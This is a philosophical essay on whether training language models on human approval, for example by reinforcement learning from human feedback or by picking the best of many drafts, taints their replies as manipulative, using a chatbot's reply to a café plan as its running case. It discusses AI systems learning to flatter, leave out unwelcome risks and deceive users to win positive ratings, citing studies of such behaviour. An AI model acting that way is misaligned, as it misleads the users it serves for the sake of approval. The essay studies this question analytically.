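# Does training on human approval taint a language model's messages as selecting them for effect does?

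## How a message can be produced for its effect

Philosophers usually treat manipulation as a form of influence distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers instead ask what explains the influence, and in particular whether the words or pictures reached the listener because of the effect that such words or pictures tend to have. An account that includes this question in its test, rather than relying on content and result alone, is a causal-history view.

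On such a view, a message can have a moral defect that no reader could find in its wording. A message has this defect, called taint here, if it is worse for having come about because of its effect on the listener. It can be tainted even if the listener does not end up worse off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour.

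Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the test hard to apply. Developers train many of them on records of how people responded to earlier replies, so everything these models write is shaped in part by a process that favoured some texts over others for their effects. That process may taint even a message written today for someone whom nobody consulted during training. There are good reasons to reject this idea of inherited taint, and some good reasons to accept it.

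### One reply, four routes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to leave a salaried job and open a café. The chatbot first praises the plan as brave and carefully thought out. It then states two real risks. The user's savings may run out before the café breaks even, and the lease may still bind the user after the café closes. The same words could reach the user in four different ways.

- Route A: a model that has learned only to imitate text writes one reply, and the chatbot sends it.
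- Route B: the same model writes 16 drafts. A second program, the scorer, predicts how well each draft would work on the user, and the chatbot sends the draft with the highest score.
- Route C: the developer uses that scorer in advance, to train the model. The retrained model then writes one reply, and the chatbot sends it. No scorer runs during the conversation.
- Route D: the developer runs route B on a large number of other prompts, keeps the winning drafts, and trains a copy of the original model to imitate them. The copy writes one reply, and the chatbot sends it.

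The user sees the same paragraph whichever route produced it, and could not identify the route by studying the text. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that this is normal for manipulative speech. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation, and Klenk doubts that anyone could reliably tell which without knowing the motive or origin of the words.

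The two risks are true, but presenting only those two could still be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, in discussing advertising and "nudges" (small changes to how a choice appears, meant to steer people), that accurate information might still manipulate through the selection of what to present. Three of the 16 drafts in route B might have mentioned a third risk, that most of the user's experience lies elsewhere, and the scorer might have marked them down because people dislike hearing it. Every sentence of the winning draft would then be accurate, but the draft would leave out the third risk because of how people react to it.

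Any chatbot reply has to open somehow and leave something out, but it does not follow that choosing the café reply's opening for its pull on the user is innocent. The same entry has a counterexample to the defence that some such choice was unavoidable. Jones is on a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other, and Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The subway case does not settle how to classify routes C and D, where nobody chooses the message for its effect at the time it is produced, but somebody has trained the system that produces it.

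### How a model learns and how it writes

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce a reply, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same café prompt can bring a different reply each time. According to Klenk's *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), older systems such as classifiers sort inputs under labels, while a generative model learns the structure of the data and can therefore produce new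 examples that resemble it.

Route A stops at imitation, but some of the people who wrote the imitated text were trying to sell things, raise money or win arguments. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that models can pick up manipulative behaviour from such data without the designer intending it, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the point for newer systems that act on a user's behalf. The model may have learned to open the café reply with praise from thousands of letters whose writers had learned that praise makes readers more receptive. Still, in route A nobody has measured or predicted the effect of anything the model itself wrote.

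A model fresh from pretraining does not yet work well as a chatbot. Given the café message, it may continue with more paragraphs of the same message, or with the rest of an imagined forum thread, since those are plausible continuations. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead. The developer collects prompts with good answers, often written by people for the purpose, and trains the model to imitate the answers by the same procedure as before. Route D also uses this technique, but the answers to imitate are drafts that scored highest for predicted effect. The scores are used beforehand to select the texts the model is trained on, and the training procedure itself doesn't use them.

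To go beyond imitation, developers need some measure of better and worse. The usual method is to show annotators two replies to one prompt and ask which they prefer. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, the reward. In the standard set-up the difference between two rewards fixes the predicted choice:

P(annotator prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

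Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two replies. If the rewards are equal, the prediction is 50%. If the café reply scores one point higher with its opening praise than without it, the reward model predicts that about 73% of comparisons would favor the version with praise. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include annotators' reasons, so an annotator who picked a reply for its accurate account of the lease contributes the same kind of data as one who picked it for its warmth.

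In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is an imperfect guide and a language model pushed too hard towards high rewards can end up writing text that scores well but that people dislike. They measure drift with the KL divergence, expressed in nats, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities to all replies and grows as those probabilities move apart. Klenk summarises the sequence as Ouyang and colleagues described it in 2022: imitation of human answers, a reward model built from human rankings, then reinforcement learning. Route C is the last step, with the scorer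 as the reward model.

Newer methods, called preference optimisation, achieve a similar result without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, uses the annotators' pairs to adjust the language model directly. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, again with the starting model as the reference point. This makes little difference to the café case, because people's responses to earlier replies have still changed the probabilities from which the program draws this one.

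Best-of-*n* leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The program samples *n* drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is the simplest kind of generation-time selection, which means any procedure that compares several candidate replies to one prompt before sending one. Route B is best-of-16. If one draft in ten opened with praise, and the reward model always ranked such drafts above the rest, about 81% of the replies sent under Route B would open with praise. Here the drafts come from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before whatever training or selection is under discussion. Reinforcement learning could also raise the share of praise to 81%, by altering the model. How closely the two procedures can match over whole distributions of replies can be determined precisely with mathematics.

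### Approval, engagement and persuasion

The scorer described so far predicts "effect", which is too broad a term. An effect signal is any training signal that records how people responded to a text. The signals now in use, and those that may be used later, differ in who responds and in what the response shows.

An approval signal consists of ratings or comparisons in which people say which reply they prefer. For years most of it came from paid annotators, who might rate advice about someone else's plan to leave a job and open a café, but would not be affected by that advice themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note growing interest in a second source, feedback such as a thumbs-up from the users whom the replies affect. They argue that maximising this feedback creates a perverse incentive, since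 manipulative or deceptive tactics can win positive feedback from users who are vulnerable to them. The distinction matters for any claim about taint because a model that has learned what satisfies a careful third party has a different history from one that has learned what pleases people in the user's own position, even if an engineer would say both were trained on approval.

Approval can also be deserved, so it is not in itself a record of flattery. A user may give the café reply a thumbs-up because they learned something new about the lease and avoided an expensive mistake. The thumbs-up then records an effect on the user that came about because the user understood a good reason.

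An engagement signal records behaviour, such as how long the conversation went on or whether the user came back the next day. It requires no judgement from anyone. A user who returns each evening to talk through the café plan produces a strong signal even if the talks are putting off the decision rather than clarifying it. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post to show next, commonly use engagement signals, and most of the philosophical examples involve these systems.

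A persuasion signal is a measured change in what the listener believes or does. To obtain one, an experimenter might ask the user before and after the conversation how likely they are to resign, or wait and see whether they do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes such measurements in experiments on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes, so the experiments can measure changes in behaviour as well as opinion. The study distinguishes efficacy, which is about outcomes for participants, from propensity, which is about how the model tries to influence them. It uses the measurements for evaluation, but a developer could also use them as a training signal. A predictor of belief change in conversation would make such training easier,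 and researchers are already working on one in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026).

Of these signals, only persuasion requires someone to decide which outcome counts as success, such as whether the user resigns or stays put. Approval and engagement can shape a model without anyone deciding what the user should do, which is one reason an account of manipulation based on intentions is hard to apply to them.

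### Why did this message occur?

*Manipulative Machines* (2022), by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, begins with a problem about intentions. Most philosophers, they observe, think that manipulating someone requires intending to get that person to do something while showing too little concern for them as an agent. But machine-learning systems do not seem to have intentions, and one cannot always appeal to the intentions of their builders instead. The four philosophers give a hypothetical example in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), a short version of the argument. An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that will interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, next to advertisements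 for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are repelled but cannot look away, so both groups keep watching. The engineer foresaw none of this, yet it is tempting to say that at least the repelled viewers have been manipulated.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, without requiring intention, would include far too much. Suppose Daniel, three months sober and recently out of a relationship built on drinking, sees a stranger at dinner who resembles his former partner, and feels an intense urge to get drunk. Seeing the stranger's face has influenced Daniel without engaging his judgement, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

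The repair is a condition on causes. A behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence the target, or others relevantly like the target, partly explains why it occurs. The stranger's looks have nothing to do with how Daniel is likely to react to them, so they drop out. The algorithm shows the insurrection videos partly because such videos keep people watching for longer than they would rationally have chosen, so it stays in. *Manipulative Machines* makes the same cut with a humbler example, mud on a pavement. Mud changes where people walk. It is not lying there because it changes where people walk, and so it does not manipulate them. (If a shopkeeper had spread it to steer them past the window, the explanation would be different and the case would be open again.)

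The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It rules out influence that is accidental or a mere by-product, but the influence must also be of a kind that bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Two phrases in the condition are important for language models. "Partly explains" sets no minimum share of the explanation. "Others relevantly like the target" means that the history need not involve the target at all. For example, a sales script honed on last year's customers can satisfy the condition when a new customer hears it. Without that phrase, the ratings behind route C would be irrelevant when the user had never rated anything.

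In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. This "indifference view" also does not require intentions, because the aim can be the function of a device. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever any individual designer intended. Klenk's main illustration is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which optimises for a goal and is otherwise unconstrained in how it gets there. When the system offers a viewer an extremist video, it selects that video regardless of whether the offer reveals any reason to watch it.

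*(Online) Manipulation*, by Klenk, gives an earlier and more exact statement. M aims to manipulate S if and only if (a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and (b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk explains that the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk means the definition to be morally neutral and suspects that influence that is careless in this way is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children. Anyone who argues that a message is tainted because it is manipulative in this sense must therefore also explain why the carelessness is bad in that case.

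Under the indifference view, even good arguments can be manipulative. In an example that Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound reasons only because sound reasons happen to win this election, and Klenk counts the politician as manipulative. The two causal-history views differ over the café reply if the scorer in route B tracks persuasion and the winning draft won because its two risks were convincing. On Pepp and colleagues' view, mentioning the risks doesn't seem manipulative, because it works through the user's rational decision-making. On Klenk's view, it seems manipulative in the same way as the politician's arguments, because the chatbot would have sent empty flattery if that had scored higher.

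In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk warns that the definition may make generative AI necessarily manipulative, which would erase a line that plausibly exists between legitimate and illegitimate uses. Klenk calls avoiding this a key challenge. A text predictor produces the sentence about the lease because it is probable, not in order to reveal a reason. Route A therefore avoids counting as manipulation only if it fails the first half of the definition, which requires that the influence aim at some goal. It is debatable whether a chatbot that a company has built to be useful and popular lacks a goal in the functional sense. Klenk tentatively suggests comparing the actual output with what the system would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. In the café example, a reply with that aim would probably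 still include the risks but might well leave out the praise.

Both views fit route B easily because their cases involve somebody choosing a tactic, or a program choosing from existing items according to a goal that applies at the time. Klenk discusses automated A/B testing, in which a website tries several designs on its visitors and then installs the winner, and best-of-16 is close to that procedure for a single message. The views are harder to apply to training. The Instagram algorithm does learn, but it learns to keep showing a sort of video that has already held people's attention. The café reply is new, and quite possibly no annotator ever saw a reply to a plan like this one. Whether the reply "occurs because" of its tendency to influence people depends on whether we take the behaviour to be this sentence of praise, the habit of opening with praise, or a general agreeableness that shows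 up in thousands of unrelated conversations. Ratings may explain the general agreeableness very well but the particular sentence only weakly. The condition in *Manipulative Machines* does not specify which of these to test.

Klenk's article also does not ask whether approval ratings might themselves turn a model's output into text selected for effect. It treats the tuning of generative AI for effective influence as a possible future use, on the ground that applications like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards goals other than predicting text. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback before releasing it in 2022. The article does describe that kind of training, but as a possible remedy in which people would mark sample outputs as more or less manipulative and the developer would train the model against manipulation. Klenk reasonably doubts that annotators are good at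 spotting manipulation. Applying the indifference view to approval ratings would not give a clear answer. Developers commonly instruct annotators to prefer accurate and informative replies, so the aim of revealing reasons indirectly helps explain the two risks to the extent that annotators follow that instruction rather than simply favouring replies that agree with them.

Four positions could fill the gap. On the inheritance view, training on effect signals taints every output of the model, so routes B, C and D all taint the café reply. On the generation-time view, a message is tainted only by selection among candidates for that message, so only route B is suspect. On the feature-by-feature view, training taints only the features of a message that the effect signal explains, and in varying degrees, perhaps the praise a good deal and the warning about the lease hardly at all. On the system-level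 view, training history taints no message, and people should judge the model's current behavior and the policy of the developer who deploys it.

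## The view that training taints every output

On the inheritance view, if a developer trained a chatbot on people's responses, its correct arithmetic is tainted as well as its flattery. Although this sounds extreme, most of the premises behind it are ordinary. They build on Pepp and colleagues' condition that a behaviour must occur partly because it tends to influence the target, or others relevantly like the target.

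1. Training on an effect signal strengthened some of the model's dispositions because replies that expressed them had pleased or moved the people who judged them.
2. Every reply that the trained model writes expresses some of those dispositions.
3. So the tendency of such replies to please or move people partly explains every reply.
4. The people who judged the earlier replies are relevantly like the user who reads this one.
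5. So every reply occurs partly because of its tendency to influence its reader or others relevantly like its reader.
6. A message that occurs for that reason is worse for it.
7. So every reply is tainted.

If the first five lines are sound, every reply meets this necessary condition, but a reply is manipulative only if it also bypasses the reader's rational decision-making. Line 6 introduces the moral claim, which is about taint, a broader notion than manipulation. The claim is somewhat plausible, since a friend's compliment means less to anyone who learns that the friend took it from a manual on winning people over, even if the compliment is true and changes nobody's mind.

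The word "partly" makes line 3 easy to defend. Pretraining explains most of what a model can write, and the user's message explains most of what it writes on a given occasion, but the ratings need to explain only some of it. Line 3 would hold even if a million comparisons had raised the chance that a reply opens with praise only from 10% to 11%.

But training also makes some outputs less likely. In the earlier café example, as praise becomes more common, the share of replies that open without it falls from 90% to 19%. A user who gets a plain opening gets it despite the ratings, which made it less likely. A defender of the inheritance view can answer that the ratings favoured other features of the same reply, such as its politeness or the fact that it is an answer at all. That is probably true of nearly every chatbot reply, but then the claim that training taints every output rests on features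 that few people would find suspicious.

Line 4 draws an inference from past raters to a present user, and the strength of that inference depends on what they have in common. If raters approved replies because they liked praise or agreement, almost every user shares that liking. But if a paid programmer approved an explanation of some code because he or she found it easy to check, a user who cannot program is not relevantly like that programmer. "Relevantly like" has to mean roughly "likely to respond to the same feature in the same way", and on that reading line 4 is true of only some features of a reply.

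### Functions that come from history

Philosophers of biology have long argued over whether a thing's history can give it a purpose. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to selected-effects theories, this is because the pumping explains why hearts exist today and the noise does not. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise this approach but call it the most widely accepted history-based account of function in biology. If this approach also applies to trained models, a reply could have the purpose of pleasing its reader even though nobody in the conversation has that purpose.

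Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. A model's habit of opening with praise fits this formula well, since the habit is there because such openings won approval, but the single café reply fits badly because it had not won any approval before the program wrote it. On a standard later formula, as Buller states it, a present instance of a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection once favoured the trait over alternatives because it had produced effects of that type. The praise in the café reply then has the function of pleasing, as long as we treat it as an instance of "opening with praise" and not of some other trait.

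*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) offers a theory of function that also covers things with no predecessors. Roughly, a thing has F as a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists because they did F. It also has F as a proper function if it was produced by a device whose own proper function is F and which normally does F by producing things of this sort. Millikan calls this second kind of function "derived". If the trained model is a device for winning approval, and it wins approval by writing replies, then each new reply has the derived function of winning approval, even if, like the café reply, it is not a copy of anything an annotator saw. It has that function even if the user hates it, just as a can opener that doesn't work is still for opening cans.

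Derived functions are the best support the inheritance view can get from biology, because they link the replies that people rated to a reply that nobody has rated. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs them, partly to account for new traits that appear within an organism's lifetime.

It is less certain that a trained model is the right sort of device. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters, rather than breeding successful models and discarding their rivals. *Functions and Populations* (2024) defends a more general theory, on which a function is an activity that caused a trait to persist or reproduce better than others within a population, and the members of a population affect one another's chances. The possible replies to a single prompt arguably form such a population,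 because their probabilities add up to one, so making one reply more likely makes the rest less likely overall. It is harder to say whether a model's dispositions compete in this way.

Millikan accepts a consequence that many people find odd: if a cosmic accident assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because it would have no history. By the same reasoning, if randomly generated parameters happened to match those of a trained chatbot, the resulting model would write the same café reply, but the reply would not have the function of pleasing people. An inheritance theorist should call that reply untainted. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* draws the opposite conclusion from this sort of accident. It argues that a training incentive is not necessary for manipulation, because a randomly initialised system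 could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner had already extended selection from organs to behaviour in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). He described natural selection, the reinforcement of an individual's behaviour by its results, and the evolution of cultures as three cases of one kind of causation, and allowed that it also occurs in machines made by living things. On this account, the approval that followed earlier praise explains the praise in the café reply, whatever the model was trying to do. Line 3 needs no further causal support. But Skinner explained human speech in the same way, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that such a history is a special defect of language models.

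Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, apply history-based functions to misleading behaviour, and their results are less favourable to the inheritance view. They call a state deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping the target from acquiring some information, and actually does so. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give the predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and lets the caller get food. A capuchin may also give the alarm because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator. The mistaken call misinforms too, but Artiga and Paternotte class it as an error, since such calls exist because they were accurate often enough.

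Suppose the café reply leaves out the third risk, the user's lack of experience. If earlier omissions won approval because they made raters think a plan was safer than it was, then part of this omission's function is to misinform. If raters simply disliked a gloomy tone, the misinformation is a by-product. The sentence about the lease is not deceptive in either case. On Artiga and Paternotte's theory, then, selection history determines whether a trained reply is deceptive, and the answer can differ from one reply to another.

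Training can also select for truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that RLHF can give a model the function of producing factually correct statements. The norms that annotators apply typically include honesty or truthfulness, so the rewards depend partly on how the world is. On this view, a trained model that states a falsehood fails to perform one of its functions. If this is right, one round of training could give the sentence about the lease the function of being true as well as that of pleasing.

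One worry is that annotators can reward only what seems true to them, which may differ from what is true. The difference is small when an annotator has looked the claim up, but it may be large when the claim is a confident statement on an obscure point of commercial law. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions the possibility that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because authoritative language fooled the people who rated them.

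A more radical proposal is that a model's functions do not depend on its training history at all. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) is about what a model's internal states represent, but its central idea also applies to a model's messages. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever task it learned in training, and the function of each part is whatever it contributes to that. The engineers need not understand the parts, just as Roman builders did not know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater, though those minerals had a function in it. On this proposal, the inheritance view loses its support from biology, but the first five lines of the argument are unaffected, because they concern what explains a reply, not what the reply is for.

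### Incentives without intentions

Computer scientists often approach this issue through training incentives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward, or decreases its loss, during training. Without further constraints, RLHF probably gives a model an incentive to win the annotators' approval by any means, including manipulation. The paper predicts that a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour systems learn in practice will come from such incentives.

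An incentive may still have no effect because the data is too limited, the training is too short, the model is too weak, or training settles on behaviour that is only better than the nearest alternatives. Line 1 of the argument therefore requires that training found the pleasing behaviour and strengthened it, which nobody can establish just by inspecting the reward.

Researchers can map incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control X if a path leads from its actions through X to its reward. In approval training, a path runs from the reply through the annotator's opinion to the reward. In route C, the developer finishes training before the conversation starts, so the opinion of the person who wants to open a café cannot affect the reward, and no path runs through it. The incentive concerned the raters, and it is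 connected to the present reply only because the user resembles them. If the developer keeps training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, however, the user's opinion lies on a path to later rewards.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) define manipulation by a language model without mentioning intent. The human must register something from the model and respond in a way that benefits the model, and one of three causes must explain the response: the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, put the person into a faulty mental state, or put the person under pressure by threatening a negative consequence. They suggest assessing benefit by the model's training objective. They include the benefit condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from accidental manipulation.

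Kenton and colleagues therefore agree with the inheritance theorist that intent is unnecessary, but they do not think an incentive is enough, since one of the three causes must also be present. They admit that their definition may be too broad, because it could include a story that plays on the emotions or a joke that relies on a brief false belief. They also suggest that someone other than the user could judge the model's behaviour, in the hope that this person would not be manipulated. That would help only to the extent that the judge differs from the user in relevant ways.

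Some papers still define deception without requiring intent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives, whatever the system's mental states. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes a similar definition from research on animals, on the ground that nobody knows how useful it is to attribute intentions to language models.

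Even if deception doesn't require intent, results alone can't establish it, as Shkolnikov (2026) shows in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Suppose a system tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. That remains true even if the coins are biased to make this outcome more common.

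An inheritance theorist would ask why the coins are biased. If someone weighted them towards concealment because concealment had worked on earlier listeners, its effect helps explain the next concealment. Shkolnikov sets a stricter condition, calling a system's preference deception-sensitive only if it changes with the advantage of misleading the recipient. Shkolnikov tested two families of models in a guessing game and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the proposed mechanism, while in other cases the information the recipient had affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer. Line 3 does not require such sensitivity, so it would still be true of a model that flattered everyone by fixed habit, whether or not flattery was useful.

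### A correct sum

Suppose a user asks a trained model for 17 × 24, and it answers 408. Annotators preferred correct answers to wrong ones, so training made correct answers more probable. The model therefore gives this answer partly because answers like it please people like the user. On the inheritance view that makes the answer tainted, though nothing seems wrong with it.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Artiga and Paternotte quote a widely used definition from biology on which a signal is an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms and "evolved because of that effect". The receiver's response must also have evolved. Accurate alarm calls meet this definition just as false ones do, so if line 6 is true, honest signalling is tainted throughout nature. The same problem arises in teaching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers a program that uses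 reinforcement learning to put maths exercises in the order that helps students most. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on it.

A defender could say that the sum is tainted, but only very slightly. This is consistent, but if the sum, the flattery and the warning about the lease all share a defect, that defect gives nobody a reason to prefer one of them to another. The defender would also need a way to measure how slight the taint is, and the argument doesn't include one. Another reply is that the model would have answered 408 before anyone rated it, so the ratings don't explain the answer. That may well be true of easy sums, but anyone who says it has given up the claim that training taints every output.

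A more promising reply is to replace line 6 with a condition on the kind of influence. Pepp and colleagues already have such a condition, and the three causes that Kenton and colleagues list play a similar role. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require that the influence be covert and exploit a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* instead requires that an injustice explain the manipulated behaviour.

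None of these conditions applies to the sum, which influences the user by being right. Covertness alone would not be enough, because hardly any users know how developers trained the model they are talking to. If that ignorance made influence covert, every output would be covert and the condition would exclude nothing. The sum is excluded because its influence does not exploit a vulnerability.

This defence succeeds, but only by giving up the conclusion that training taints every output. Once the view includes a condition on the kind of influence, approval training makes a reply manipulative only if the reply also influences its reader in the wrong way. The praise in the café reply may do so, but the two risks probably do not.

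A defender of this view could appeal to Klenk's indifference view, which can count even sound reasons as manipulative. If annotators had preferred the wrong answer, 418, the same training would have taught the model to give it, so the procedure seems indifferent to the truth. But a developer who tells annotators to prefer correct answers is not indifferent to the truth. A schoolchild would also have learned to answer 418 from a teacher who rewarded it.

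### People are trained too

Children who get smiles for saying thank you say it more often, and doctors keep using phrases that they learn will calm a patient. Selection for effect may also have shaped the human capacities for language and reasoning. Kenton and colleagues mention a suggestion that animal communication, including human language, evolved primarily for deception, and a larger literature according to which its main function is social bonding. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), propose that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. If selection for effect taints everything a selected capacity produces, it taints every argument anyone has ever given, including the argument for the inheritance view.

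Approval training may still be harmful, but a history of selection for effect cannot be enough to taint a message unless something distinguishes a model's history from a person's. A standard that judges messages by the kind of influence they have does not need that distinction, because it applies to people and models alike. A friend and a chatbot may both be at fault for flattery, but neither is at fault for giving a correct sum.

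Scale does not explain why a model's sentence should be tainted if a person's sentence with the same sort of history is not. Natural selection, which shaped people, also worked on a large scale. Scale does make a model's bad habits more damaging and more urgent to correct, because a developer can train a model on a vast number of comparisons, and the resulting habits can reach a vast number of users.

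Who sets the reward matters more. Parents, friends, teachers and strangers all shape how a child talks. They want different things, and some of them want what is good for the child. A single company may choose a model's annotators, write their instructions and profit from the result. This difference seems morally relevant, but people can be trained this way too. An employer might drill call-centre staff in the phrases that best stop customers from cancelling, and those phrases also sound tainted. The objection applies whenever someone has rewarded a speaker's effect on listeners for private gain, whether the speaker is a person or a model. This objection is narrower than the inheritance view, and it would be strange to apply it to the answer 408 even if a company paid for every rating.

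People can also question and try to change the habits they were trained into, such as flattery, while a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation. But people are not very good at questioning themselves. Mercier and Sperber stress how readily people find support for what they already think, and how much better they reason when others argue back. Small children can hardly revise their habits at all, yet few people would say their thank-yous are tainted. And a user can ask a model to check its draft for flattery, and the developer can retrain the model.

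Revision does matter in that it adds a later cause. Millikan holds that conscious intentions have proper functions that match their contents. So when a friend mentions the lease to warn the user, the remark's function is to warn, whatever first led human beings to talk. A model without intentions cannot acquire a function in that way. But if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, its training may already have given it the function of saying what is true, and in that case its sentence about the lease is not so different from the friend's.

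## The view that only choosing among drafts taints a message

Suppose two friends each write to someone they hope to win over. One writes a single warm letter, in a style learned from years of noticing what people like. The other writes 16 letters, shows them to strangers who resemble the recipient, and posts the one that moved the strangers most. Other people's reactions shaped both writers, but only the second used predicted reactions to decide what this recipient would read, and only the second seems suspect. The generation-time view applies the same judgement to language models. It holds that Route B of the café example is suspect because a program compares drafts of the reply, and that Routes C and D are not suspect, whatever the developer did during training.

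Much of the view's appeal comes from how concrete the comparison is. Under route B the program holds 16 texts and 16 scores, and anyone who saved them could read the 15 drafts that the user never saw. If the scorer marked down the three drafts that mentioned the user's inexperience, the scores explain why the user did not hear about that risk. If the mention had not affected the scores, the user would have had a 3 in 16 chance (about 19%) of hearing about it, all else equal. Route C provides no similar list, because the model wrote only one reply.

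In route B, the comparison also concerns this user, because the scorer's prediction is about the person who sent the café message. The prediction may be wrong, but it can still be the reason for choosing what to tell them. The argument for inherited taint depended on inferring something about the present reader from the people who judged earlier replies, and that inference was weak where the two had little in common.

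On this view, choosing among drafts is necessary for taint but need not be sufficient. A defender can add that the influence on the message must also be of the wrong kind. With that condition, a correct sum is untainted even if it was chosen from several drafts. A child's habitual thank-you is untainted because the child doesn't choose among drafts.

Training on other people's ratings can satisfy Pepp and colleagues' test, so a generation-time theorist needs a narrower one, in which the explanation of a message must include a comparison made for that message. By this test, a sales script honed on last year's customers becomes untainted once an employee reads it out by rote. To make that acceptable, the theorist would have to show that carrying out a trained habit differs in some important way from picking words for their effect.

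### A reward can shape a model without becoming its goal

Liking sugar and fat helped human ancestors survive when calories were scarce. People now eat ice cream, though it doesn't increase their number of offspring and they don't eat it for that purpose. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that organisms carry out the adaptations selection left them with and do not pursue reproductive success as a goal. A trained model could likewise have habits that won approval in training without pursuing approval as a goal. It might open the café reply with praise out of such a habit, and do the same with a user who finds praise irritating.

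But Yudkowsky also distinguishes a screwdriver's cause, shape, consequences and meaning to whoever picks it up, and points out that only the shape is in the screwdriver. This poses a difficulty for the generation-time view, because on a causal-history view, whether a message is manipulative depends on what caused it. In his essay, the cause of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. By analogy, the cause of the model's praise includes the earlier praise that people approved of, even if nothing in the model now aims at approval.

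Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), concludes that a definition of optimisation should refer to the algorithm inside a system. Some computer scientists hoped to use results to distinguish systems that pursue an outcome from those merely shaped to produce it. One such definition counts a system as optimising a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. Filan gives two counterexamples. A lid keeps water in a bottle far better than no lid would, but it is only a rigid object that some optimiser designed. Filan's liver greatly increases Filan's bank balance, since a person without a liver earns nothing, but it seems wrong to describe the liver as maximising income.

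By that standard, a trained model that writes one pleasing reply may be closer to a lid than to a designer of lids. The reply could still be manipulative. A con artist's letter does not optimise anything either, but it is manipulative because of how the con artist came to write it.

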